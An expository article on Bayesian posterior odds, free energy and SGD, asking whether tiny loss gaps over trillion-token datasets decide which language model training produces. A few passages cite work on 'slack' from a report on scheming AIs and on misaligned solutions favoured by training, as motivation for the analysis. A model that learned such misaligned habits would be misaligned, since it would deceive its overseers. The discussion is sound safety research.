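# Do trillion-token datasets make tiny loss differences decisive? Posterior odds, free energy and stochastic gradient descent

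## Loss, likelihood and Bayesian updating in language-model training

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and developers now train these models on trillions of words and word fragments. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two rival hypotheses change exponentially with the amount of data. This suggests that, with so much data, even a tiny difference in predictive accuracy should determine which of two candidate models training produces. The argument matters for AI safety because many forecasts about trained systems depend on whether training can end in a model that does slightly worse than the best one available.

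### From next-token probabilities to the probability of a dataset

Language models work on tokens, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, defines as words or word-fragments. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text x₁, x₂, …, x_T gives the probability of the whole text under the model:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

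Such products are far too small to handle directly, so one takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The loss on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, a token with probability 1/100 has a loss of 4.6, and a token that the model predicted with certainty has a loss of zero. These losses are in nats, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) converts to bits by dividing by ln 2, so a nat is about 1.44 bits. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) calls the sum of these losses over a text both cross-entropy loss and negative log-likelihood. In statistics, "likelihood" means the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data.

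Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the average loss, in nats per token. It follows that for a dataset of n tokens and a model with average loss L on it,

n × L = −log p(dataset)

This is an exact identity if "the probability of the dataset" means the product of the model's probabilities over all the documents. For example, *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.63 on held-out text for a billion-parameter model trained on about 20 billion tokens of web text. If that loss is in nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token was about 7%. A dataset of 20 billion tokens at that loss has a probability of about exp(−53 billion).

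Even a perfect model would have a nonzero loss, because text is not fully predictable from what precedes it. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the source, and *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) identifies the excess above it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution lies from the true one. Comparisons between models therefore rest on differences in loss. Donoway and colleagues explain that, by Shannon's source coding theorem, the loss on a token is the length of the code needed to transmit it with the model as codebook. A model that is better by 0.01 nats per token would shorten the encoding of those 20 billion tokens by about 36 megabytes.

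The empirical loss, L_n, is the average loss over the n tokens of the training data. The population loss is the expected loss over the source of that data, which developers estimate with held-out text. The two can differ greatly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks that learn addition modulo a prime. In grokking, such a network reaches near-zero empirical loss early but fails on examples outside the training set for a long time before abruptly improving on them. Bayesian updating depends on the empirical loss, because it uses only the observed data, but developers want a model with a low population loss.

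### Bayes' rule for two hypotheses

Let A and B be two hypotheses about the source of some data D. Bayes' rule in odds form is

P(B | D) / P(A | D) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(D | B) / P(D | A)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the ratio of the two probabilities given the data. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a bag holds nine fair coins and one that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it 100 times and gets 60 heads. The prior odds of fair against biased are 9 to 1. The probability of this particular sequence is 0.5¹⁰⁰ with a fair coin and 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰ with the biased one. The first probability is 0.134 times the second, so the posterior odds are 9 × 0.134, or about 1.2 to 1. Because of the prior, the coin is still slightly more likely to be fair, at 55%, even though the proportion of heads exactly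 matches the biased coin's.

The same sum works in terms of loss. A fair coin costs 0.693 nats on every toss. The biased coin costs 0.511 on heads and 0.916 on tails, which averages to 0.673 over this sequence. The loss gap is 0.0201 nats per toss, over 100 tosses it comes to 2.01, and exp(−2.01) is the factor of 0.134 again. In general, writing ΔL for the loss of B minus the loss of A on the data,

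posterior odds of B against A = prior odds × exp(−n ΔL)

With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the gap per toss is unchanged, but the odds in favour of the fair coin drop to about one in 62 million, and no reasonable prior would make it the more likely hypothesis. A language model is trained on many orders of magnitude more observations than this.

Applying the rule one toss at a time multiplies the odds for the fair coin by 0.83 for each head and by 1.25 for each tail, and the order of the tosses does not affect the result. Going over the same toss again provides no new evidence and must not change the odds. The result also depends on chance. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time will show 55 heads or fewer in about 18% of runs of 100 tosses. At exactly 55 heads, the empirical gap between the hypotheses is almost zero and the odds stay near 9 to 1, although the population gap is still 0.0201.

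### What counts as a hypothesis for a network

The hypotheses are obvious for coins. A network has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and there is more than one way to divide the possibilities into hypotheses.

The most direct choice is to treat each complete setting of the parameters, w, as a hypothesis. Given a prior density φ(w), which encodes how plausible each setting is before seeing any data, the posterior density is proportional to φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)). But parameters vary continuously, so any one exact setting has probability zero, and the ratio of two densities depends on the coordinates used for the parameters. Many settings also compute exactly the same thing, so it would be odd to treat them as competing hypotheses. In Levine's example, if a column of one weight matrix is zero, one can change the corresponding row of the preceding matrix freely without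 affecting the output.

A region U of parameter space avoids this. One adds up the likelihood over all the settings in the region, weighting each by its prior density, and compares the totals. Minus the logarithm of the total is the free energy of the region, which Cullen and colleagues write as

F_n(U) = −log ∫_U exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The posterior odds of a region U against a region V are then exp(F_n(V) − F_n(U)), so the region with the lower free energy has more posterior probability. A region can have low free energy because it contains settings with a very low loss, or because it contains a great many settings with a fairly low one. If the loss were the same everywhere in both regions, the odds would equal the ratio of their prior volumes for any n. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the distinct regions where posterior probability concentrates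 "internal models", and describes Bayesian learning as selection between them as the dataset grows. Its experiments define a region only softly, with a bell-shaped prior centred on the parameters that training reached.

One can also take the function that the network computes from inputs to outputs, rather than its parameters, as the hypothesis. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) does this, and defines the prior probability of a function as the probability that randomly drawn parameters produce it. To make functions countable, the paper considers networks that sort inputs into two classes, and treats two networks that fit the training set as the same function if they also agree on every input in a test set. The likelihood is 1 if the function labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. For functions that fit the training set, the posterior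 odds therefore equal the prior odds, and the loss does not affect them.

Text is not deterministic, so in language modelling every candidate gets a graded likelihood rather than being simply ruled in or out. The outputs are also real-valued probabilities, so an exact function generally occupies as little of parameter space as an exact parameter setting. One therefore has to group similar functions, which again means comparing regions of parameter space. Treating these groups as two hypotheses with a single loss gap between them is a simplification. It is harmless when the loss hardly varies within each group, but otherwise one has to ask how much of the group has the low loss.

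### Stochastic gradient descent

Nobody trains a large network by computing a posterior. Developers start from random parameters and improve them step by step with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a relative of it. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of B examples, computes for each example the gradient of the loss (the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the parameters a short way against the average:

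w_{t+1} = w_t − (η / B) × Σ ∇ℓ_i(w_t), with the sum over the B examples in the batch

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i, and the learning rate η sets the step size. The batch average is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) write in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the noise variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/B. They also describe AdamW as a very common default for large-scale training. AdamW is a variant of SGD that rescales the step separately for each parameter and shrinks the weights a little at each step. For the billion-parameter model above, Fazla and colleagues tried batches of 64 sequences, which took 152,588 steps to process the 20 billion tokens, and batches of 2,048, which took 4,769.

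Each token appeared at most once in those runs. Most large pretraining runs (pretraining is the long initial phase on general text) also pass over their data only once. Every batch is therefore new to the model, so the loss on it just before the update is a fair estimate of the population loss at that moment, and memorising past batches does little to lower that loss. Because the parameters change between batches, the logged losses do not add up to n × L_n for any single model. Donoway and colleagues interpret their sum as the code length of the data under a codebook that improves during transmission.

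Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, observe that pretraining increasingly repeats data instead of making a single pass, because the stock of public human text grows more slowly than demand for it. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for between one and 16 passes, or epochs, and asked how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss on held-out text. A token in its second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs when training was short relative to model size, and after about ten when it was long.

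For the Bayesian argument, n should count distinct tokens, since repeated tokens add no new evidence. An exact Bayesian learner would therefore gain nothing from a second pass over the data, but a second pass improves a model trained with SGD nearly as much as new text would. At these sizes, a single pass of SGD evidently leaves much of the evidence unused, and to that extent SGD differs from Bayesian updating.

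The update formula gives another reason for caution, because n does not appear in it. In the posterior, n multiplies the loss, so a larger dataset sharpens every comparison between hypotheses. In SGD, a larger dataset means more steps, which are much alike except that practitioners vary η and B on a schedule. Such choices can affect the final loss. Fazla and colleagues trained the same billion-parameter architecture on the same number of tokens from the same corpus, and the loss ended at 2.68 with small batches, 2.67 with large ones and 2.63 with batches that grew during training. Over 20 billion tokens, a gap of 0.05 nats would be decisive under Bayes' rule, yet ordinary training produced the worse model as readily as the better one. This does not refute the Bayesian argument, since the small-batch run might have closed the gap with more steps or a better learning rate, but it does mean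 we cannot assume that training ends where the posterior is concentrated.

Carlsmith (2023), in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*, uses "slack" for the room that training leaves for models that do less well on the training objective than they could. For Bayesian learning, whether a very large n removes slack depends on loss gaps, priors and the volumes of regions, and mathematics can answer much of the question. The answer may not carry over to SGD because, according to Levine, the mathematical theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD.

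## How a tiny loss gap becomes overwhelming posterior odds

Taking logarithms turns the odds formula for two hypotheses into a sum:

log posterior odds of B against A = log prior odds − n ΔL

On this scale, zero means even odds, a negative number favours A, and each 2.3 nats changes the odds by a factor of ten. The gap is multiplied by n, while the prior odds are counted only once.

The formula is exact when ΔL is the gap in empirical loss. It does not require the tokens to be independent, because each model's probability for a token is conditioned on the tokens before it. If ΔL is instead the gap in population loss, nΔL is the expected value of the sum of the per-token loss differences, and the actual sum fluctuates around it.

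*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI alignment, gives a formula for the log odds between two regions of parameter space. For large datasets, the leading term is again n times a loss gap, here the gap between the minima at the centres of the two regions. The correction for complexity grows only as log n.

### How many tokens developers use

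Several models described in 2025 and 2026 were trained on tens of trillions of tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion for a model with a trillion parameters, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports 36 trillion for a small Qwen3 model. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports 29.2 trillion. Microsoft AI (2026) pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated data, and Xiaomi reports 48 trillion for MiMo-V2.5, which takes images and sound as well as text.

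Another model, MiniMax M3, is also reported to have been trained on about 100 trillion tokens, but this figure is less certain. When MiniMax released M3, it announced that it could now scale its training data "to the order of 100 trillion tokens". This describes how much its data pipeline can supply, which may not be how much M3 was trained on. However, NVIDIA, which offers M3 in its catalogue, states that the model was trained on about 100 trillion tokens of interleaved text, images and video.

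All these totals can overstate n, because they may include repeated text, which adds no evidence, or image tokens, which have no loss if the model takes in images without predicting them. The examples below therefore use n = 10¹³, or ten trillion. That would be too high for Kimi K2 only if more than a third of its tokens were repeats.

### The odds at ten trillion tokens

Suppose A's loss is 10⁻⁹ nats per token lower than B's. On a geometric average, A then gives the correct token 1.000000001 times the probability that B does. Over 10¹³ tokens, the difference adds up to 10⁴ nats. With even prior odds, the posterior odds in favour of A are exp(10,000), or about 10⁴³⁴³ to 1.

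Odds of 100 to 1 require a total gap of only 4.6 nats, since ln 100 is about 4.6. Over ten trillion tokens, that is about 4.6 × 10⁻¹³ nats per token. Over Xiaomi's 48 trillion tokens, if all of them counted, it would be just under 10⁻¹³. With a larger gap of 10⁻⁹ nats per token, reaching 100 to 1 takes 4.6 billion tokens on average, which is less than 0.05% of the ten trillion.

Because the gap multiplies n, errors in the token count hardly matter for gaps of this size. If only a tenth of the data were distinct, the odds at a gap of 10⁻⁹ would fall from 10⁴³⁴³ to 10⁴³⁴, which is still practically certain.

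Gaps this small are far below anything that developers report. Losses for the billion-parameter runs described earlier are rounded to two decimal places, which can hide differences of just under 0.01. Over ten trillion tokens, a difference of 0.01 adds up to 10¹¹ nats, a hundred billion times more than it takes to shift the odds noticeably. So two models with the same published loss could still differ enough for Bayes' rule to make one of them practically certain.

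### What a gap can pay for

Odds of 10⁴³⁴³ to 1 would overwhelm any prior about a coin, but networks are far more complicated than coins, and priors over them can be as lopsided as the likelihoods.

One way to see this is to express priors as lengths. An ideal code spends k bits on an outcome of probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a hypothesis with prior probability 2⁻ᵏ takes k bits to state. To transmit a dataset, one can state a hypothesis and then encode the data with it, and the total length in bits is

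k + n L_n / ln 2

The hypothesis with the shortest total length also has the highest posterior probability. If A's loss is lower than B's by ΔL, A is therefore more probable as long as its own description is less than nΔL / ln 2 bits longer than B's. Choosing hypotheses by total length is called the minimum description length principle, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note is equivalent to Bayesian inference in some regimes.

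The table shows the effect of various loss gaps when n is 10¹³. The odds assume an even prior, and the last column gives how much longer A would have to be for the two hypotheses to end up equally probable.

| Loss gap (nats per token) | Total difference (nats) | Odds in favour of A | Break-even extra length of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹³ | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.4 bits |
| 10⁻¹² | 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 14 bits |
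| 10⁻⁹ | 10 thousand | 10⁴³⁴³ to 1 | 1.8 kilobytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 million | 10^(4.3 million) to 1 | 1.8 megabytes |
| 10⁻³ | 10 billion | 10^(4.3 billion) to 1 | 1.8 gigabytes |

If A takes 1.8 kilobytes more to state than B, about as much as 300 words of plain text, the prior favours B by 10⁴³⁴³ to 1, so such odds are not absurd. A hypothesis that is one megabyte longer needs a loss advantage of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ to make the posterior odds even. A megabyte holds half a million weights at 16 bits each, or about two millionths of the 229.9 billion parameters that *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports for its model.

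The same calculation shows how much complexity a large dataset can support. Storing all of that model's parameters at 16 bits each takes 460 gigabytes, or 0.087 nats per token when spread over its 29.2 trillion training tokens. A model that guessed uniformly among the 200,064 entries of its vocabulary would have a loss of 12.2, so encoding the weights and the data together takes fewer nats than uniform guessing once the trained model's loss drops below about 12.1. A difference in complexity can rival the evidence from the data only when two good models have nearly equal losses.

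Suppose the same ten-digit telephone number appears several times in the data. B gives every digit a probability of one in ten, so it needs 33 bits to encode each appearance. A is identical except that the number is built in. Stating the number takes 33 bits, and suppose the rule for when to use it takes another 43, which is enough to single out one position among 10¹³. A's description is then 76 bits longer than B's. If the number appears twice, A encodes the data in 66 fewer bits, and the odds are still 1,000 to 1 against it. If the number appears three times, A encodes the data in 100 fewer bits, and the odds are ten million to 1 in its favour, although the loss gap is only 6.9 × 10⁻¹² nats per token.

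### Rare tokens

As the telephone number illustrates, a gap in average loss need not be spread evenly over the data. If two hypotheses agree everywhere except on a fraction f of the tokens, where their losses differ by d nats on average, then ΔL = f × d. A difference of 1 nat on one token in 10⁹ gives a gap of 10⁻⁹ nats per token, the same as in the example above.

Multiplying by n gives

n ΔL = (number of tokens on which they differ) × d

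In ten trillion tokens, something that happens once in a billion tokens happens ten thousand times. Each time, A gives the correct token a probability 2.7 times as high as B does, so the odds in favour of A rise by that factor. Five occurrences are enough to raise the odds to 148 to 1. A single token would raise them to 100 to 1 if A had given it a probability of 0.5 and B had given it 0.005. The trillions of other tokens don't affect the odds, so the size of the dataset matters only because a larger one contains more of the relevant cases.

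The argument therefore seems to leave little room for even rare flaws. For a Bayesian learner with ten trillion tokens, a flaw that shows up once in a billion tokens provides ten thousand pieces of evidence against the flawed model, even though its effect on the average loss is so small that one might expect training to tolerate it.

The odds also depend on the size of the disagreement, and small disagreements affect them disproportionately little. Suppose that some context occurs once in 10⁹ tokens and that two continuations are equally likely after it. A gives each of them 50%, while B gives one 51% and the other 49%. B's loss is then higher than A's by an average of 0.0002 nats per occurrence. Ten trillion tokens contain about ten thousand occurrences, so the expected difference is 2 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1 against B. If B gave 60% and 40% instead, its error would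 be ten times as large, but its expected excess loss would be about a hundred times as large, at 204 nats, and the odds against it would be more than 10⁸⁸ to 1. So even after ten trillion tokens, a Bayesian learner can leave some probability on models that are slightly wrong about how likely a rare behaviour is, but almost none on models that are very wrong about it.

Gains and losses on different tokens also cancel. If B loses 10,000 nats on one rare kind of text but gains 20,000 on another, B wins easily despite its flaw. A third hypothesis that combined the strengths of both would beat them, provided the network can represent it and the prior does not penalise it too heavily. The odds formula compares only the hypotheses it is given, and a flawed one can win because nothing better is available.

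### When the losses are equal

If ΔL = 0, the term nΔL vanishes, and

log posterior odds = log prior odds

for every n. A hypothesis that was nine times as probable as its rival before training is still nine times as probable after ten trillion tokens, or after ten trillion more of the same kind.

Ties between parameter settings matter only when the settings compute different functions. Suppose A and B assign the same probabilities in every context in the training data and differ only after some phrase that never occurs there. Their empirical losses are exactly equal, so the data cannot favour either, however differently the two would behave if someone typed the phrase. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training distribution does not single out one solution. They argue that many parameter settings can satisfy the training objective equally well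 while solving the problem in qualitatively different ways and generalising differently to new situations. More text of the same kind would not distinguish A from B, but a handful of examples containing the phrase could.

When the loss gap is well below 1/n, the data have little influence and the prior largely determines the posterior odds, even if the gap is not exactly zero. At n = 10¹³, for example, a gap of 10⁻¹⁵ adds up to 0.01 nats and changes the odds by 1%. This threshold shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

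Exact ties may be uncommon in practice. A network uses the same parameters for everything it does, so a change that alters its behaviour on unseen text will probably also shift its predictions on familiar text a little. If those shifts average more than about 10⁻¹³ nats per token, they determine whether the posterior favours A or B. But they may have nothing to do with the behaviour we wanted to compare, so the posterior may favour the worse-behaved model.

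Two regions of parameter space can have equal loss at their minima and still have posterior odds that differ from their prior odds. The posterior odds also depend on the volume of nearby settings with almost the same loss, which enters through the log n term.

### The premises of the argument

Getting from this arithmetic to a claim about trained models takes four premises:

1. The two hypotheses differ in training loss.
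2. The summed difference over the training data is close to n times the expected gap.
3. The terms for the prior and for complexity grow more slowly than n.
4. SGD selects between hypotheses in the way that the Bayesian posterior does.

If all four hold, then with enough data, training almost always ends in the hypothesis with the lower loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the Bayesian part of this argument by comparing a simple but misaligned solution with a complex but aligned one that has lower loss. They conclude that for large enough n, the region around the aligned solution dominates the posterior, so developers get what they asked for. They add that at finite n the simpler solution may dominate instead.

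The first premise is easy to satisfy, because almost any two models that behave differently on the training data will differ slightly in loss. But the argument favours whichever model has the lower loss, which may not be the one developers would prefer. If a bad habit lowers the loss on the training text by even 10⁻⁹ nats per token, the same reasoning favours the model with that habit.

The second premise connects the loss gap on the actual data, for which the formula is exact, to the gap in population loss, which is what people usually mean when they call one model better than another. This premise can fail if chance fluctuations exceed the expected difference.

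The third premise is trivially true for a fixed pair of hypotheses in the limit of infinite data, because their prior odds do not change with n. But n is finite, and a network has so many parameters that prior terms can be very large. To offset A's 10⁴-nat advantage, the region around B would need exp(10,000) times the prior volume of the region around A. With 229.9 billion parameters and a roughly uniform prior, B's region would have that much volume if it were wider by about four parts in a hundred million along each parameter.

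The premise can also fail when the hypotheses grow with the data. Suppose a model stores every ten-digit number that appears only once. By the calculation above, storing each number takes 76 bits and saves only 33. If the count of these numbers grows in proportion to the text, so does the total deficit, and more data never makes storing them worthwhile. Storing them lowers the training loss, but the posterior odds still favor a model without them. The argument is therefore much stronger for general patterns that recur as the data grow than for one-off details.

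The fourth premise is the only one about how developers train networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state it as a hypothesis that SGD finds parameters that the posterior favours, and that its preference after t steps resembles that of a posterior for some n that increases with t. They acknowledge that these parameters are not necessarily the most probable ones. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how large n is. If SGD behaved like a posterior with some other inverse temperature β, β would replace n in the arithmetic, and a gap of 10⁻⁹ would matter only if β were around a billion or more.

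## Sampling noise, dependent tokens and models that are all wrong

The second premise is that the difference in loss between the two models, summed over the training data, is close to n times the gap in their population loss. Whether this is true depends on how much the loss difference varies from token to token.

Let dᵢ be B's loss on token i minus A's. The log-likelihood ratio in favour of A is the sum of the dᵢ, and it behaves like a random walk. Each token moves it up or down, with a slight upward drift if A is the better model. If the dᵢ are independent, with mean ΔL (here the gap in population loss) and standard deviation σ, then after n tokens the sum has

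mean nΔL and standard deviation σ√n

The drift grows in proportion to n and the noise only in proportion to √n, so the better model eventually leads. At a given n, A leads on average by √n × ΔL/σ standard deviations. The sum is approximately normal for large n, so the worse model is ahead with probability about Φ(−√n ΔL/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

### When one of the hypotheses is true

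Suppose that A is the true source of the data and that B's probabilities are close to A's. Write B's probability for a token as A's multiplied by (1 + ε), where ε is small and varies between tokens. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so ε averages to zero when A generates the tokens. The difference in loss on a token is −log(1 + ε), or about −ε + ε²/2. Its mean is therefore half the average of ε², while its variance is approximately the average of ε² itself. This gives

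σ² ≈ 2ΔL, so A leads on average by about √(nΔL/2) standard deviations

In the earlier coin example, if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the variance of the loss difference is 0.0395 per toss, close to the 2ΔL of 0.0403.

For a gap of 10⁻⁹ nats per token and ten trillion tokens, A's expected lead is 10,000 nats with a standard deviation of 141. B would need a fluctuation of 71 standard deviations to get ahead, so the premise is safe here. It is fairly safe even when the expected lead is only 10 nats, since B is then ahead in about 1.3% of datasets.

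There is also a bound that needs no approximation. If A is true, the expected value of the likelihood ratio P(D | B) / P(D | A) is at most 1, because weighting each ratio by P(D | A) and summing gives a sum of B's probabilities. The probability that the data favour B by a factor of at least k is therefore at most 1/k. A Bayesian who starts with even odds will reach 100 to 1 for the false hypothesis at most 1% of the time, whatever the size of the dataset.

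### When both hypotheses are wrong

In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) calls a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters matches the distribution that generated the data. Language models are almost certainly misspecified, since no setting of a network's weights is likely to reproduce exactly how people write. Jewson notes that more data reduces the influence of the prior but generally does not reduce the effect of misspecification.

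In the long run, the posterior favors the model with the lower loss even when every model is misspecified. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source, which are those with the lowest population loss. Several hypotheses may tie for the lowest loss. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) had already shown that the posterior can end up confined to a set of more than one point, and gave an example in which it never settles within that set.

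At finite n, the noise changes if both models are wrong, because the relation σ² ≈ 2ΔL holds only when one of them is true. σ² then reflects how much the models differ from each other, while ΔL reflects only how much better one is on average. Two models with different strengths can each predict millions of tokens better than the other and still have almost the same average loss.

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) shows the difference with a coin example. The true coin is fair, and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 42% or 60% of the time. The first is less wrong, by 0.0074 nats per toss. Yet in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, the second gets a posterior probability above 99%. If the first hypothesis were true, the bound above would limit this to at most about 1% of datasets. Changing the second hypothesis from 60% to 40% leaves the loss gap exactly the same,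 because the two values are equally far from 50%. But both hypotheses then err in the same direction, σ is almost nine times smaller, and Yang and Zhu find that the less wrong one dominates.

Now suppose two language models have a gap of 10⁻⁹ nats per token and σ = 0.01, so their probabilities for the correct token are typically within about 1% of each other. After 10¹³ tokens, A's expected lead is again 10,000 nats, but the standard deviation is about 32,000. The expected lead is only 0.32 standard deviations, so the worse model is ahead about 38% of the time. When it is ahead, it is usually far ahead. A result one standard deviation below the mean gives odds of about 10⁹⁴⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the worse model.

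The table follows the same pair of models as the dataset grows, assuming an even prior.

| Tokens | Average lead of A (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) | Chance that B is ahead | Chance that neither leads by 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 0.01 | 32 | 50% | 12% |
| 10⁹ | 1 | 316 | 49.9% | 1.2% |
| 10¹¹ | 100 | 3,200 | 49% | 0.12% |
| 10¹³ | 10,000 | 32,000 | 38% | 0.01% |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | 400,000 | 200,000 | 2.3% | 0.0003% |

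After a billion tokens the posterior is almost always decisive, but it is right only slightly more than half the time. It takes n = 4σ²/ΔL², or 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, for A to lead by two standard deviations, which is several times more than the largest dataset described above. If σ were 0.1, it would take a hundred times as many tokens.

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove the general result behind these numbers. They let the dataset grow while the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood ratio between two misspecified models stay comparable. The posterior probability of the better model then tends to either 0 or 1, and the chance that it tends to 1 is Φ of the mean divided by the standard deviation. If the two models are equally good, one of them gets a posterior probability near 1 rather than one half, and which one depends on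 the sample.

With ten trillion tokens, the smallest gap we can resolve at two standard deviations is 2σ/√n, or 6 × 10⁻⁹ nats per token when σ is 0.01. This is about 14,000 times the gap that gave odds of 100 to 1 when we ignored noise, but it is still smaller than any difference in loss that a developer could measure. The second premise therefore holds for measurable differences, but it fails for the very small gaps that made the argument striking.

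Despite this failure, the posterior still favours the model with the lower empirical loss on the training data. If that model is B, then B predicted those tokens better, but A might have done better on another sample of the same kind of text.

### Spurious certainty in published research

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain a puzzle in phylogenetics, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees from genetic sequences. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind used 739 DNA positions from five species of great apes and gave its preferred tree a probability of 0.9999. Later analyses have often given contradictory trees probabilities of essentially 100%, depending on which species the researchers included or which evolutionary model they assumed.

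Yang and Zhu simulated sequences from a known tree of four species with a very short internal branch. Some positions evolved faster than others, but the analysis assumed a single rate. Every candidate model was therefore wrong, though the one with the true tree was less wrong than its two rivals. Yang and Zhu write that the Bayesian method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable". They simulated 1,000 datasets at each sequence length. With 1,000 positions, a wrong tree got a posterior probability above 99% in 3.8% of datasets. This share rose to 16.6% with 10,000 positions, then fell to 9.7% with 100,000 and to zero with a million.

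In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in economics. A well-known study had compared nine versions of a model of the economy and found a posterior probability of 0.99 for one of them. Oelrich and colleagues reran the comparison on 1,000 resampled datasets. In 35% of them, one version had a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same version, and five different ones exceeded that level at least once.

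For linear regression, they also worked out what determines the variance of the Bayesian log-likelihood ratio, which averages over each model's parameters. The variance is large when the two models approximate the source in very different ways, when each is flexible in ways that the other is not, and when both underestimate how noisy the data are. Flexibility that the models share does not increase the variance.

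For language models, the amount of noise depends on which models one compares. Two networks from separate training runs probably differ a little on almost every token, so the noise between them may well be greater than in the example above. But a copy of a network might be identical to the original except for a flaw that raises its loss by 1 nat on average on one token in a billion. If the increase on those tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats, the total increase over ten trillion tokens is about 10,000 nats, with a standard deviation of about 300. The network without the flaw then has the lower total loss by about 30 standard deviations, even though both networks are misspecified.

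So noise undermines the argument mainly for models that differ in many unrelated ways. The argument about rare flaws still largely holds if the candidates include a repaired copy of the flawed model.

### Weakening the likelihood

Statisticians have proposed several remedies for overconfidence. Most raise the likelihood to a power below 1, and the result is called a power posterior. In terms of inverse temperature, this is a warm posterior, with β smaller than n.

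Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, motivate the idea with a simulation in which standard Bayesian inference goes badly wrong. The task is to predict y from x. About half of the data points lie exactly at (0, 0), and the rest scatter randomly around y = 0. The candidates are polynomials of degree up to 50, and all assume that the scatter is equal everywhere. The best candidate is the simplest, a flat line, and it has substantial prior probability. But as the data grow, the posterior moves to more and more complex models that predict y poorly.

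The reason is that averaging over many wrong curves can imitate something that no single curve can represent. If the curves all pass close to (0, 0) but disagree elsewhere, their average prediction is confident at that point and uncertain away from it, which matches how the data behave. Grünwald and van Ommen use the term "hypercompression" for cases where the posterior average has a lower loss than the best individual hypothesis. They say that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who cares only about that loss. Language-model developers care about it too, but they normally deploy one set of weights instead of a posterior average, and a single draw from such a posterior could be much worse than the average. The example is a simulation with a deliberately awkward data source, and they leave open how often real data behave like this.

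Their remedy, SafeBayes, uses the data to set the exponent, which comes out at about 0.4 in this example with 100 data points. A constant exponent of that size would barely affect the trillion-token argument, because it would still leave 4,000 nats of a 10,000-nat lead.

A proposal by Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, would have a much larger effect. They assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that the model could have produced, so they condition on the model's data being close to the observed data instead of identical to it. The resulting "coarsened" posterior is approximately a power posterior with exponent 1/(1 + n/α), where α expresses how much misspecification one wants to tolerate. In terms of β,

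β = n / (1 + n/α)

which is close to n for small datasets but never exceeds α. Miller and Dunson test whether a coin is fair with α = 1,250, which corresponds to tolerating an error of about two percentage points. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects fairness with near certainty, while the coarsened one continues to favour it. If the coin lands heads 56% of the time, both reject it.

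Choosing α for a language model means deciding which loss gaps are too small to matter. If α is a million, a gap of 10⁻⁹ nats per token changes the odds by only 0.1%, however many tokens there are.

But lowering β does not make the comparison more accurate. It shrinks the expected lead and the noise by the same factor, so with even prior odds the same hypothesis stays ahead. In the example with σ = 0.01, β would have to fall from 10¹³ to around 3 × 10⁸ for the log odds to fluctuate by about 1 nat. The posterior would then be suitably uncertain, but it would still give the worse model the higher probability 38% of the time.

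McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that in moderate to large samples the exponent has almost no effect on the posterior's predictions, because the posterior concentrates around the same parameters anyway. Their proof does not cover coarsened posteriors, which never fully concentrate, and they say that Bayesian neural networks never satisfy its assumptions. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines a proposal to choose the exponent by comparing data simulated from the fitted model with the real data, and proves that in a standard linear model this comparison cannot distinguish one exponent from another.

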